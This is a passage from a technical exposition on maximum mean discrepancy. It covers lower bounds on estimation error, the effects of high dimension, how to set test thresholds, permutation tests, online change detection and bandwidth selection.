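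For n = 1,000, the bias δ is about 0.0105, while the share of tosses that land on x has a standard deviation of 0.0158. Nobody can reliably tell from the sample whether the coin is fair, and therefore whether the MMD is 0 or 0.0149. The rate is 1/√n because the MMD grows in proportion to δ, while the evidence of bias in each toss grows with δ².

### Smooth densities do not help

In their 2016 paper on MMD, Tolstikhin and colleagues showed that the limit on the rate for coin tosses also holds when P and Q are distributions on Rᵈ with infinitely differentiable densities.

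Their first theorem concerns the Gaussian kernel and compares two identical Gaussian distributions with two whose means differ slightly. If n is the smaller sample size, every estimator is off by at least

(1/8) · √(1/(d+1)) · 1/√n

with probability at least 1/5 in the worst case. The constant in front of 1/√n is 0.012 for d = 100 and 0.00125 for d = 10,000. The upper bound does not shrink with dimension, so a gap opens between them as d grows.

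The factor comes from the choice of Gaussians. In many dimensions, two draws from a Gaussian as wide as the bandwidth have almost no similarity, so the proof uses a variance of order η²/d. But a shift in a known direction is easy to detect in such a narrow distribution, so it can be no longer than about η/√(dn) if it is to go undetected. The MMD shrinks with the shift.

The second theorem removes the dimension from the constant. It covers universal radial kernels, which depend only on the distance between two points, including the Gaussian, Matérn and inverse multiquadric kernels. For a Gaussian kernel, the lower bound is 1/(20√e) · 1/√n, or about 0.030/√n, with probability at least 1/14. The proof draws the shifted mean μ at random from a small cube, so an estimator cannot be designed around a known μ. This replaces Le Cam's single alternative with a random one, which statisticians call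 a fuzzy hypothesis.

The theorem is correct, but its published proof contains an error. The proof requires the average of exp(n⟨μ, μ′⟩/σ²) over two independent shifts μ and μ′ to stay bounded as d grows, where σ² is the variance of the Gaussians. The paper's formula gives about 0.55^d for this average, which by Jensen's inequality cannot be below 1. The formula is too small by a factor of 2 in each coordinate, and the corrected value, about 1.10^d, grows without limit.

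We can recover the result with the coin example by replacing the points x and v with two very narrow Gaussians centred on them. The densities are then infinitely differentiable, blurring the points cannot make the two cases easier to tell apart, and the MMD hardly changes. This gives a constant as close to 0.236 as we like in every dimension, with probability above 1/4. The same argument works for the other radial kernels.

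### Tilting one distribution in opposite directions

The coin example has a more general version that needs neither coordinates nor densities. Cribeiro-Ramallo and colleagues worked it out in July 2026 and proved the rate 1/√m + 1/√n on general topological spaces. Earlier lower bounds for MMD covered radial kernels on Rᵈ and, in work by Chamakh and Szabó, one unbounded kernel on the real line. The new construction has four steps.

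1. Start with a distribution P₀ and a bounded continuous function φ that averages zero under P₀ without being zero almost everywhere.
2. Tilt P₀ in opposite directions. Multiply its probabilities by 1 + εφ to get P and by 1 − νφ to get Q, with ε = a/√m and ν = b/√n for fixed positive numbers a and b. The total probability stays 1 because φ averages zero. Since φ is bounded, no probability becomes negative once the samples are large enough.
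3. Write g for the average of φ(x)k(x, ·) under P₀. The mean embedding of P is μ_P₀ + εg and that of Q is μ_P₀ − νg, so the MMD is (a/√m + b/√n)·‖g‖. The norm of g is positive because P and Q differ and the kernel is characteristic.
4. Compare this pair with the case in which both distributions equal P₀ and the MMD is zero. Since log(1 + z) ≤ z, a draw from P adds at most ε²·E φ² to the KL divergence and a draw from Q at most ν²·E φ². Over the whole data the sum is at most (a² + b²)·E φ², and the sample sizes have cancelled.

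Le Cam's method then implies that every estimator is off by at least half the MMD in step 3 with a probability that does not depend on m or n. The opposite signs matter because if both tilts went the same way with ε = ν, P and Q would be identical and the MMD would be zero.

The simplest instance uses two oppositely biased coins, with φ equal to 1 at x and −1 at v. For equal sample sizes and a = b = √2/3, the KL divergence is again at most 4/9, but the lower bound on the error rises from 0.236/√n with only one biased coin to 0.333/√n.

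The assumptions are mild. The kernel must be characteristic, and some distribution P₀ with a finite average of √k(x, x) must admit a non-constant, bounded continuous function φ. On a separable metric space, any bounded continuous kernel that generates at least one non-constant function meets the second requirement. The kernel can also be unbounded, because only φ has to be bounded. The paper also proves a 1/√n lower bound for estimating a single mean embedding, the kernel Stein discrepancy and the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion. This last quantity is the MMD between a joint distribution and the one its variables would have if independent.

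For unbounded kernels, however, the rate is only a lower bound on the error. Estimators achieve it when the tails are light, but no estimator has a guaranteed rate over all distributions with a mean embedding, because a sample can miss a rare and very distant point.

### The rate is settled, the constant is not

For a bounded characteristic kernel, the upper and lower bounds on the error shrink at the same rate, so the usual estimators are optimal up to a constant factor. The table compares the constant c in the error c/√n for a Gaussian kernel and two samples of n points each.

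| Bound | c | Probability of an error of c/√n or more |
|---|---|---|
| Standard upper bound | 7.84 | at most 0.05 for every pair |
| Upper bound with sharper constants | 3.86 | at most 0.05 for every pair |
| Lower bound from two biased coins | 0.333 | at least 0.26 for some pair |
| Tolstikhin and colleagues, any dimension | 0.030 | at least 0.07 for some pair |
| Tolstikhin and colleagues, first theorem at d = 100 | 0.012 | at least 0.20 for some pair |

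The standard upper bound is about 260 times the dimension-free lower bound of 2016, which is too loose to help someone plan a sample size. Under the sharper upper bound, 5,970 points per sample are enough to keep the error below 0.05. The 2016 bound, with its constant of 0.030, does not rule out even a single point, since 0.030/√1 is already below 0.05. The coin example shows that with 44 points, any estimator is off by 0.05 or more at least a quarter of the time in the worst case. Cribeiro-Ramallo and colleagues do not give a numerical value for their constant, which depends on the kernel and on the choice of P₀ and φ. Their theorem also holds only for large enough samples.

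### The distance itself can shrink with dimension

A dimension-free error is only useful if the distance being estimated stays well above it. The lower-bound proofs use narrow distributions, which keep that distance from collapsing, but it can become tiny for wider ones. For Gaussians with variance 1 in each of 100 coordinates and a kernel with η = 1, the MMD is at most 1.7 × 10⁻¹², whatever their means. An estimator that always returns zero would therefore have an error no larger than that, but it would give no information about whether the distributions differ.

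Widening the kernel as the dimension grows prevents this collapse but not the decline. Let P and Q be Gaussians with variance 1 in every coordinate and means a distance of 1 apart. With η² = 2d, the closed formula for two Gaussians becomes

MMD² = 2 · (d/(d+1))^(d/2) · (1 − exp(−1/(4d+4)))

For large d this is about 0.303/d, so the MMD falls like 0.55/√d. The average squared distance is 2d between two draws from the same distribution and 2d + 1 between two draws from different ones. The extra 1 changes the similarity less as the number of coordinates grows.

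| Dimension d | MMD with η² = 2d | MMD with η = 1 | Points per sample for a clear signal, η² = 2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 11 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.036 | 28 |
| 100 | 0.055 | 6.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 85 |
| 1,000 | 0.017 | 2.9 × 10⁻¹²⁰ | 270 |

The last column gives the approximate sample size at which the true squared MMD equals three standard deviations of the unbiased estimate when P = Q. This size grows roughly as √d. The worst-case bound requires larger samples. Even its sharper version needs about 90 points per sample at d = 1, and about 5,000 at d = 100, before the error limit falls below the distance. The actual noise in the squared estimate also falls as d grows, because the similarities between pairs vary less, but the true squared MMD falls faster.

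### Falling power in high dimensions

In *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014), Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues challenged the belief that kernel tests work well in high dimensions. They attributed this belief partly to the fact that the bound on estimation error does not depend on dimension. But small estimation error does not imply high power, the probability of reporting a difference when there is one.

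Reddi and colleagues also objected to how earlier experiments had raised the dimension. If P has its mean at the origin, Q's mean can be set to (1, 0, …, 0) or to (1, 1, …, 1) as coordinates are added. In the second case, every new coordinate adds evidence, and the KL divergence grows as d/2. Gretton and colleagues used the second option in one experiment and found that power barely fell. In another 2012 paper, some of the same researchers shifted only one coordinate, and power fell fast. Reddi and colleagues propose holding the KL divergence constant, which they call a fair alternative, so that the information per draw stays fixed. Real shifts need not follow this rule. For example, a change of camera can alter every pixel, in which case more pixels provide more evidence.

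Under fair alternatives, power fell with dimension in all their two-sample simulations, at every bandwidth tried. For shifted Gaussians, the squared MMD falls like 1/d if the bandwidth grows like √d, and exponentially if the bandwidth grows any more slowly. For shifted Laplace distributions with a Laplace kernel, √d is too slow and the bandwidth has to grow like d. A better kernel can therefore slow the decline considerably.

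As the dimension d grows, the MMD shrinks faster for differences in spread than for differences in mean. In another of their examples, P and Q are centred Gaussians that differ only in one coordinate, which has variance 4 under P and 1 under Q. With η² = 2d, the MMD is 0.29 for d = 1 and 0.0098 for d = 100. The sample size needed for a clear signal, in the same sense as above, rises from about 21 to about 2,600, compared with a rise from 11 to 85 for the shifted mean.

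*Two Sample Testing in High Dimension via Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (Gao and Shao, 2021) reviews a result by Zhu and Shao that, when the dimension far exceeds the sample size, MMD permutation tests respond mainly to differences in the coordinates' means and in the sum of their variances. Pairwise distances are nearly equal in that setting, and over such a narrow range a Gaussian kernel is almost a straight line. It therefore behaves much like a low-degree polynomial kernel, which compares only low moments.

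The MMD can be very small even when two distributions are easy to tell apart. As an extreme example, let P be a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, and let Q consist of d independent fair coin tosses with values −1 and 1. P and Q have the same mean and variance in every coordinate. With η² = 2d, the MMD is 0.094 for d = 1 and 0.0005 for d = 100. Detecting the difference clearly in 100 dimensions would take about a million points per sample, even though you could tell which distribution a single point came from by looking at it.

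Related tests have similar weaknesses. *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019) describes a distance-based independence test that has no useful power in high dimensions when two vectors depend on each other nonlinearly but their coordinates are uncorrelated. However, Gao and Shao prove that when the dimension is only moderately high relative to the sample size, an MMD estimate divided by its estimated standard deviation can detect differences in means, variances, covariances and higher-order features with high power.

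### The opposite trade-off in Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance between the two shifted Gaussians is 1 in every dimension, because it measures how far probability has to move. But its estimates converge more slowly as the dimension grows. Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2019), in *Estimation of Wasserstein distances in the Spiked Transport Model*, consider two samples of size n from distributions on a bounded cube. For d > 2, the error of the plain estimate shrinks like n^(−1/d), and they prove that no estimator of the distance can do better than about (n log n)^(−1/d) in the worst case. *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) gives the corresponding result for estimating the distribution itself, where no method improves on n^(−1/d).

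Ignoring logarithms, halving the worst-case error in estimating Wasserstein distance takes 2ᵈ times as much data. That is about 1,000 times as much in 10 dimensions and 10³⁰ times as much in 100, while MMD needs four times as much in both. The difference arises because sample points lie far apart in high dimensions. Two draws from a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions are typically about 14 apart, and even the nearest of 1,000 draws is about 11 away. Two samples of 1,000 from the same distribution therefore have a Wasserstein distance of at least about 11, which is enough to obscure a true shift of 1. MMD avoids this problem because its functions are too smooth to fit the gaps between sample points, but that smoothness also makes the measured shift small in high dimensions.

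The Wasserstein rate can improve when P and Q differ only within a subspace of k dimensions, even if that subspace is unknown. Niles-Weed and Rigollet recover roughly the k-dimensional rate by searching for the projection that separates the samples most. The search takes a lot of computation, and they give evidence that no efficient algorithm can exploit this structure. In a standard model where algorithms learn about the data only through statistical queries, the number of queries needed grows exponentially with d.

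## Setting an alarm threshold for one test and for repeated tests

An MMD estimate can be above zero even when two distributions are identical, so a positive value alone is not evidence that they differ. With a characteristic kernel, the biased estimate is zero only when both samples contain the same values in the same proportions, which almost never happens with continuous data. Two samples of 1,000 points each from N(0, 1) typically give a biased MMD estimate of about 0.029 with η = 1, and the unbiased estimate is positive in about 36% of such comparisons.

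A test therefore compares the estimate with a threshold and reports a difference only when the estimate is larger. The false alarm rate is the probability of reporting a difference when P equals Q. Raising the threshold lowers this rate but also lowers the power to detect a real difference. The usual procedure is to choose the highest acceptable false alarm rate, α, and then look for the lowest threshold that keeps the rate at or below α. The examples below use α = 0.05 unless stated otherwise.

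### A threshold that works for every distribution

When P equals Q, the true MMD is zero and the estimate consists entirely of error, so a concentration inequality gives a threshold directly. For two samples of m points and a kernel with values between 0 and K, the average estimate is at most √(2K/m). Gretton and colleagues show that the estimate exceeds this value by ε or more with probability at most exp(−ε²m/(4K)). Setting that probability equal to α gives the threshold

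√(2K/m) · (1 + √(2 log(1/α)))

For K = 1 and m = 1,000, the first factor is 0.0447 and the second is 3.448, so the threshold is 0.154. It depends only on the kernel's bound, the sample size and α, so an engineer can set it before any data arrive. For samples of different sizes m and n, *Maximum Mean Discrepancy on Exponential Windows for Online Change Detection* (Kalinke, Heyden and colleagues, 2022) replaces √(2K/m) with √(K/m + K/n).

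The distribution-free threshold of 0.154 is very cautious. It is more than five times the typical value of 0.029, and for N(0, 1) a threshold of about 0.049 would keep false alarms at 5%. In the running example, the mean shifts by half a standard deviation and the MMD is 0.217. With 1,000 points per sample, the estimate still exceeds 0.154 more than 99% of the time. But detecting this shift 80% of the time takes roughly 600 points per sample with the distribution-free threshold, compared with roughly 80 with the exact one.

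Other distribution-free thresholds are higher still. Gretton and colleagues' threshold for the unbiased estimate of squared MMD is (4K/√m)·√log(1/α), or 0.219 at 1,000 points. The squared MMD in the running example is 0.047, and the threshold doesn't fall below that until each sample has about 21,600 points. Zhu, Chen and Chen (2018), in *Exponentially Consistent Kernel Two-Sample Tests*, use a bound that comes to 0.298 for MMD itself at the same sample size. They describe the bound as loose, but they prove that with this threshold the probability of missing a given difference falls exponentially as the samples grow, and that no test with the same limit on false alarms has a faster exponential rate. This result is about large samples, however. In the running example, the threshold stays above the true distance until each sample has about 1,900 points, and at 1,000 points the test would almost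 always miss the shift.

The table puts these values on the scale of MMD, for 1,000 points per sample, K = 1 and α = 0.05.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Root of the average squared estimate when both samples come from N(0, 1) | 0.029 |
| Exact threshold for N(0, 1), from the limiting distribution | 0.049 |
| Distribution-free threshold, with the sharper constants for nonnegative kernels | 0.122 |
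| Distribution-free threshold of Gretton and colleagues | 0.154 |
| True MMD in the running example | 0.217 |
| Threshold of Zhu and colleagues | 0.298 |
| Root of the threshold for the unbiased squared estimate | 0.468 |

### The distribution of the estimate when P equals Q

The exact threshold of 0.049 comes from the distribution that the estimate follows in large samples when P equals Q. The difference between the two sample embeddings is then pure noise, spread over many directions of the RKHS. Let λ₁, λ₂, … be the variances of the embedded data along its principal directions. In direction l, the difference is approximately normal with variance 2λ_l/n for two samples of n points, so its square is 2λ_l/n times a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom. Adding the directions and subtracting the mean gives the limit for the unbiased estimate:

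n · MMD_u² → 2 Σ λ_l (z_l² − 1)

where the z_l are independent standard normal variables. For the biased estimate the −1 disappears. The λ_l are the eigenvalues of the centred kernel, which is the inner product of k(x, ·) − μ_P and k(x′, ·) − μ_P.

For N(0, 1) and a Gaussian kernel with η = 1, the largest eigenvalues are 0.236, 0.127, 0.034 and 0.016, which make up 98% of the sum of all eigenvalues. The weighted sum 2 Σ λ_l z_l² exceeds 2.36 with probability 0.05. Dividing 2.36 by 1,000 and taking the square root gives a threshold of 0.049. Under the same limiting distribution, the chance of exceeding the distribution-free threshold of 0.154 is well below one in a billion.

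The eigenvalues depend on P, so in practice they are unknown, but one can estimate them from the pooled sample by centring the table of kernel values and dividing the centred table's eigenvalues by the number of points. Gretton and colleagues also fit a standard family of curves to the first few moments of the MMD estimate, and mention a gamma distribution as a substitute that takes less computation but is generally less accurate.

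A normal approximation would be simpler still, but it fails when a few eigenvalues dominate. In the example above, a normal threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate gives about 7%, and one set for 0.1% gives about 1.7%. The relative error is largest far out in the tail, where repeated testing puts the threshold. The approximation can work better for high-dimensional data, because many directions of similar size add up to something close to a normal distribution. Gao and Shao prove that the estimate divided by its estimated standard deviation approaches a standard normal as the dimension and the sample sizes grow together, and find that the approximation can improve with dimension.

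Another way to remove the unknown weights is to divide each squared difference by the variance in its direction and keep only the first T directions. The large-sample limit is then a chi-squared distribution with T degrees of freedom. Lacroix, Michel and colleagues (2026), in *Non-asymptotic two-sample kernel testing with the spectrally truncated normalized MMD*, found this approximation visibly miscalibrated with 50 points per sample. For samples of equal size, they derived a larger threshold with a finite-sample guarantee. In their simulations, an estimated version of this threshold controlled the false-alarm rate and lost little power.

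### The permutation test

A permutation test avoids both the worst-case bound and the unknown eigenvalues by creating comparisons in which any difference is due to chance.

1. Compute the estimate from the two actual samples.
2. Pool all m + n points, divide them at random into groups of m and n, and compute the estimate again.
3. Repeat step 2 B times, and let b be the number of reshuffles whose estimate is at least as large as the original one.
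4. Report the p-value (1 + b)/(1 + B), and raise an alarm if it is at most α.

For the samples {0, 1, 2} and {1, 2, 3}, the biased estimate of the squared MMD is 0.220. There are 20 ways to divide the six numbers into two groups of three. Two of them give 0.988, eight give 0.339, eight give 0.220 and two give 0.151. Since 18 of the 20 splits, including the original, give at least 0.220, the p-value is 0.9. Swapping the two groups leaves the estimate unchanged, so even the most extreme split has a p-value of 2/20, and two samples of three points can never produce an alarm at the 5% level.

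The test keeps its false alarm rate at or below α for any sample size, any P and any kernel, provided the data are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws are exchangeable when P equals Q. The estimate from the original split is then equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 estimates from the original and the B random splits. The test raises an alarm only if the original ranks among the top α(B + 1), rounded down. With B = 999 and α = 0.05, that is the top 50 of 1,000, so the false alarm rate is exactly 5% if no two estimates are equal. Ties can only raise the p-value, so they cannot push the rate above 5%.

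The added ones in the formula count the original split. Without them, the false alarm rate can exceed the chosen level. With B = 20 and a level of 0.05, using b/B raises an alarm when b is 0 or 1, which happens with probability 2/21, or 9.5%, when there is no shift. The correct formula raises an alarm only when b is 0, which has probability 1/21, or 4.8%.

According to Gao and Shao, the reshuffling test takes (m + n)² · d · B operations for d-dimensional data. A program can avoid much of this work by computing the table of kernel values once and summing the stored values for each reshuffle, since reshuffling only changes which entries belong to which group.

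Treating the two samples differently before the test can break exchangeability. A bandwidth computed from the pooled data is safe, because reshuffling leaves the pool unchanged. If the bandwidth depends on which point belongs to which sample, the program has to choose it again in every reshuffle or choose it on separate data. Repeated requests from one user are also not exchangeable with requests from different users. When each user appears in only one of the samples, reshuffling whole users instead of single requests restores the guarantee, provided the users are independent. Hourly traffic that changes smoothly over the day is harder to handle, because a random reshuffle removes the dependence between neighbouring hours and usually makes the threshold too low.

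### No test has guaranteed power at a fixed sample size

A permutation test controls false alarms without any assumption about P, but no test can guarantee power without assumptions about the distributions. The power of an MMD test with a characteristic kernel approaches 1 as the samples grow, for any fixed pair of different distributions. But Gretton and colleagues show that for any two-sample test, with or without a kernel, and any fixed sample size, there are two different distributions that the test will probably fail to distinguish.

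Their construction starts with m² independent draws from P. Let Q be the distribution that gives each of these points probability 1/m². A sample of m points from Q contains no repeats with probability

(1 − 1/m²)(1 − 2/m²) … (1 − (m − 1)/m²)

which approaches e^(−1/2), about 0.607, as m grows. (The paper gives 0.63 as a lower bound, which is slightly too high once m reaches 10.) If there are no repeats, the sample is simply m fresh draws from P, since the m² points came from P in the first place. The test then raises an alarm no more often than its false alarm rate allows. At the 5% level its power, averaged over the possible choices of Q, is therefore at most 0.607 · 0.05 + 0.393, or about 0.42, and at least one Q does no better than the average. Starting with 100m² draws instead makes repeats so rare that the limit falls to about 5.5%, hardly more than the false alarm rate.

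If P is continuous, its total variation distance from such a Q is the maximum possible, but their MMD is tiny. The MMD is typically about 0.00065 when m = 1,000, P = N(0, 1) and η = 1.

A guarantee about power therefore needs an assumption about the size or kind of the difference, such as a minimum MMD. With 1,000 points per sample, the error of the estimate stays below 0.122 with probability 0.95, so the distribution-free test, whose threshold is 0.154, detects any difference with an MMD of at least 0.154 + 0.122 = 0.276 at least 95% of the time. Without such an assumption, the absence of an alarm does not show that the distributions are equal, or even similar.

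### How false alarms accumulate

A 5% false alarm rate applies to a single test. A team that tests its deployment data every week for a year should expect 2.6 false alarms if the distribution never changes. If the tests are also independent, the chance of at least one false alarm that year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%, and the first comes after an average of 20 weeks with weekly tests or 20 days with daily tests.

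Weekly tests are usually not independent, because they share a reference sample. If that sample is unusual, many of the weekly MMD values will be too high. The expected number of false alarms is still 2.6 a year, but some teams see none all year and others see one every few weeks. A reference sample much larger than each weekly sample weakens this effect.

The Bonferroni correction, which is the union bound applied to tests, divides α by the number of tests and is valid however the tests depend on each other. With 52 weekly tests and α = 0.05, each test runs at level 0.05/52, or about 0.00096. A permutation test then needs at least 1,039 reshuffles, because its p-value with B reshuffles cannot fall below 1/(B + 1). At 1,000 points, the distribution-free threshold rises from 0.154 to 0.211, and the exact threshold for N(0, 1) rises from 0.049 to about 0.075. In the running example, raising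 the distribution-free threshold reduces the power in any one week from over 99% to about 64%. With the exact threshold, the test still detects the shift almost every time.

Kalinke and colleagues recommend the correction for a method that checks every possible change point in a stream of t observations, but they write it as the threshold divided by t − 1. This lowers the threshold, but the correction should raise it. The correct version replaces α with α/(t − 1) in the threshold formula.

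Monitoring often has no planned end, so there is no fixed number of tests to divide α by. One solution is to run test number t at level α/(t(t + 1)). These levels add up to α over infinitely many tests, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α. Later tests become strict. With one test a week and α = 0.05, the level in week 52 is 0.000018.

Repeatedly adding data to the same two samples and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 is also unsafe. Each test is valid on its own, but the estimate fluctuates as the samples grow, and even if P equals Q it will eventually cross any threshold that is right for a single test. Stopping at a time that depends on the results requires a threshold designed for that.

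### Overlapping windows

A weekly test can take up to a week to detect a change. To react sooner, a detector can compare the most recent points with the reference data every time a new point arrives. If each comparison uses the latest 50 points, consecutive comparisons share 49 of them, so their MMD estimates are strongly correlated. A Bonferroni correction ignores this correlation and would set the alarm threshold higher than necessary.

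Li, Xie and colleagues (2015), in *Scan B-Statistic for Kernel Change-Point Detection*, account for the overlap. Their detector compares the newest B₀ points with each of several reference blocks of the same size, averages the unbiased estimates, and divides by the standard deviation that the average has when nothing has changed. It raises an alarm when the result exceeds b. The false alarm rate has little meaning for a detector that runs without end, so they use the average run length, which is the expected time to a false alarm when the distribution never changes. For large b it is approximately

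(e^(b²/2) / b) · √(2π) · B₀(B₀ − 1) / ((2B₀ − 1) · ν)

where ν is a correction factor between 0 and 1 that depends on b and B₀. For B₀ = 50, a threshold of about 3.16 gives an average run length of 5,000 points. A sequence of independent standard normal values would exceed 3.16 about once in 1,270 steps. With overlapping windows the crossings come in clusters, so the first cluster takes longer to arrive. Raising the threshold to 4 increases the average run length to about 91,000.

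This formula treats the statistic as normal, although its distribution is skewed to the right, so the calculated thresholds tend to be too low. The error was large in a related method that searches a fixed stretch of data for a change. On recordings of background noise, with blocks of up to 50 points and a 1% false alarm rate, the formula gave a threshold of 3.23, while resampling the real data gave 4.85. Correcting for skewness raised the formula's value to 4.61. Anyone with enough reference data should check a calculated threshold by running the detector on stretches known to contain no change.

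The other measure of a detector is its detection delay, the expected time from a change to the alarm. Li and colleagues set the average run length to 5,000 and used a window of 20 points on 20-dimensional Gaussian data. When the variance doubled in five coordinates, their detector took 9.1 points on average, compared with 25.5 for Hotelling's T², a classical statistic for shifts in the mean. When the mean shifted, Hotelling's T² took 2.5 points and their detector took 4.2. Their detector took 23 points to detect a one-dimensional change from a Gaussian to a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance, but this figure understates the delay because it includes only sequences in which the alarm came within 50 steps.

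The window size limits what such a detector can find. A single test needs roughly 80 points per sample to detect the half-standard-deviation shift reliably, so a window of 20 will often be too small to detect it, however long the shift lasts. A window of 1,000 would be large enough, but the hundreds of old points still in it would delay the detection of a large change.

### Thresholds for a stream with no end date

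*Optimal Online Change Detection via Random Fourier Features* (Kalinke and Gavioli-Akilagun, 2025) describes a method that tests several window sizes at once, so the user doesn't have to choose one. After n observations, it compares the last 1, 2, 4, 8, … points with all earlier points, so it needs no separate reference sample, and the number of comparisons grows only like log n. It stores sums of random Fourier features instead of the data. For a window of w recent points, the method multiplies the estimated MMD by √(w(n − w)/n) to put all window sizes on the same scale. It raises an alarm when any of the scaled values exceeds a threshold.

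They give distribution-free thresholds for two kinds of guarantee, both for kernels with k(x, x) = 1. To make the average run length at least γ, the threshold is

√2 + √(2 log(4γ log₂(2γ)))

which is 6.56 for γ = 10,000. To keep the probability of ever raising a false alarm below α, the threshold has to grow with n:

√2 + √(2(log(n/α) + 2 log(log₂ n) + log(log₂(2n))))

For α = 0.05, the threshold for repeated tests is 7.39 after 2,000 observations and 8.60 after a million, compared with 3.45 on the same scale for a single distribution-free test. Statisticians call the guarantee for repeated tests anytime-valid because it holds whenever the user looks at the results or decides to stop. The proof uses a union bound over all block sizes and all times, with error levels that shrink fast enough to add up to α.

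A long average run length is the weaker guarantee. If false alarms arrive at a constant rate, a detector with an average run length of 10,000 observations has a 9.5% chance of raising a false alarm in the first 1,000, and it will eventually raise one. That may be acceptable when an alarm takes someone a few minutes to check, but not when it automatically takes a model out of service.

Both thresholds lead to long delays. If the half-standard-deviation shift follows a long stable period, the threshold of 6.56 requires about (6.56/0.217)², or 914, points in the recent block before the shift raises an alarm. On images of handwritten digits that changed from 0 to another digit, the distribution-free threshold led to longer delays than one set by simulation from pre-change data. It still detected every change reliably, except the change to 5 when the guaranteed run length was 100,000.

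The detection delay grows like 1/MMD², so halving the distance makes the delay about four times as long. Kalinke and Gavioli-Akilagun prove an upper bound on the delay of order log(2t₀/α)/MMD², where t₀ is the number of observations before the change. The bound requires bounded data, enough random features and a long enough stable period. They also prove that, in the worst case, no method with the same limit on false alarms can improve on log(1/α)/MMD² by more than a constant factor. The upper bound is useless for planning because its constant is too large. The paper gives the constant as about 3, but it divides where the proof needs to multiply, and correcting this raises the constant to about 26,500. For the running example, the theorem would require a stable period of over 20 million observations.

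### Memory that adapts to the data

A detector can gradually reduce the weight of old data instead of using blocks. It keeps a weighted average of the embedded points and, at each step, multiplies all existing weights by a forgetting factor λ slightly below 1. This average is about as precise as an equally weighted average of (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) points, which is 199 points for λ = 0.99 and 19 for λ = 0.9. After a change, new data take 69 steps to make up half the weight when λ = 0.99 and 7 steps when λ = 0.9. A larger λ therefore reduces noise but slows the response to a change.

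Jiang and Bodenham (2026), in *Adaptive online kernel changepoint detection*, adjust the forgetting factor as the data arrive. Their method measures the squared RKHS distance between each new point and the weighted average of earlier ones, and changes the factor in the direction that would have reduced this distance. In their simulations, the factor stayed near 1 while the data were stable, dropped soon after a change and then recovered. With random Fourier features, the time and memory needed for each new point do not grow with the length of the stream. They derive a threshold that limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, assuming that the forgetting factors are fixed in advance and approach 1 quickly. Because the method's own factors depend on the data, they calibrate the threshold separately for the experiments.

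Their alarm depends on the squared length of the weighted average embedding, not on its distance from a reference, which makes some changes hard to detect. With a Gaussian kernel, shifting the whole distribution leaves the squared length of μ_P unchanged, at 0.577 in the running example. The squared length falls by at most 0.012 while the memory contains a mixture of old and new data, then returns to its old value, apart from small effects of the changing memory length. This kind of detector can therefore catch a pure shift only during the transition.

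NEWMA, a 2020 method by Keriven, Garreau and Poli, compares two weighted averages whose forgetting factors discount old data at different rates. Its signal rises after a shift but fades once data from before the shift has little weight in either average. If a detector instead compares recent data with a stored reference sample, its signal lasts as long as the shift does.

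## Choosing the bandwidth and kernel for sensitivity

With unlimited data, an MMD test with any characteristic kernel detects every difference between two distributions. At a given sample size, its sensitivity depends on how large the squared MMD is relative to the noise in its estimate. The bandwidth changes both, and a poor choice can raise the number of points needed to detect a difference from a few dozen to more than ten thousand.

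### A bandwidth that is far too small or far too large

The table uses the closed form for Gaussian distributions to compare N(0, 1) with N(0.5, 1), the running example, and with N(0, 4), which has the same mean but twice the standard deviation. The signal counts as clear when the true squared MMD equals three standard deviations of the unbiased estimate for two samples from N(0, 1).

| Bandwidth η | MMD, shifted mean | Points per sample for a clear signal | MMD, doubled spread | Points per sample for a clear signal |
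|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.029 | 700 | 0.041 | 360 |
| 0.1 | 0.092 | 210 | 0.129 | 110 |
| 1 | 0.217 | 49 | 0.307 | 24 |
| 10 | 0.049 | 34 | 0.024 | 140 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 34 | 0.0003 | 12,600 |

At η = 0.01, hardly any two points count as similar, so the estimate depends on a few very close pairs. For small bandwidths, the squared MMD falls in proportion to η, but the noise falls only in proportion to √η. Each further tenfold cut in the bandwidth therefore multiplies the required sample size by about √10.

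A very large bandwidth also makes the MMD tiny, but this does no harm in the running example because the noise falls as fast as the squared distance. For a wide kernel, k(x, y) is close to 1 − (x − y)²/(2η²), so the squared MMD is close to the squared difference in means divided by η². The test then becomes a comparison of means, which is the right test for a pure shift in the mean. It works very poorly for the doubled spread, because the means are equal and the difference appears only in much smaller terms of the kernel's expansion.

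The wide kernel works for the shift only if the threshold shrinks along with the noise, as a permutation threshold does. The distribution-free threshold does not depend on the bandwidth. With η = 10, it stays above the true MMD until each sample has about 9,800 points, compared with about 500 for η = 1.

### The median heuristic

The most common default sets η to the median distance between pairs of points in the pooled sample, which is about 0.98 in the running example. For standard Gaussian data in d dimensions, the median is about √(2d) when d is large, so the kernel widens automatically as coordinates are added. This default adds almost no computation, since the test needs the pairwise distances anyway, and a permutation test remains valid with it.

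The heuristic fails when the distributions differ on a much smaller scale than their overall spread. A standard benchmark called Blobs is built to show this. P is a mixture of nine round Gaussian clusters on a 3 × 3 grid with spacing 1, and Q has the same clusters except that most are stretched along a diagonal. In the version used in *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (English, Fukumizu and Suzuki, 2026), a cluster has a standard deviation of 0.17 in each coordinate. The paper's median rule works coordinate by coordinate and gives a bandwidth equivalent to η ≈ 0.65, nearly four times that standard deviation. With 360 points per sample and a 5% false alarm rate, the test raised an alarm in 5.5% of trials, about as often as it would if P and Q were identical.

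### Maximising power on held-out data

A more ambitious approach estimates which kernel would give the test the most power. If P and Q differ, the unbiased estimate in large samples is roughly normal, with mean MMD² and standard deviation σ/√n. The threshold has the form c/n. The power is then approximately

Φ(√n · MMD²/σ − c/(σ√n))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. As n grows the first term dominates, so the best kernel is essentially the one with the largest ratio J = MMD²/σ. *Meta Two-Sample Testing* (2021) sets out the usual procedure:

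1. Divide each sample into a training part and a test part.
2. Estimate J on the training part for each candidate kernel, adding a small constant to the estimated variance for stability, and keep the kernel with the highest value.
3. Run a permutation test with that kernel on the test part.

In the running example with η = 1, J is 0.163, σ is 0.289 and c is about 1.5. With 80 points per sample, the formula gives a power of about 81%.

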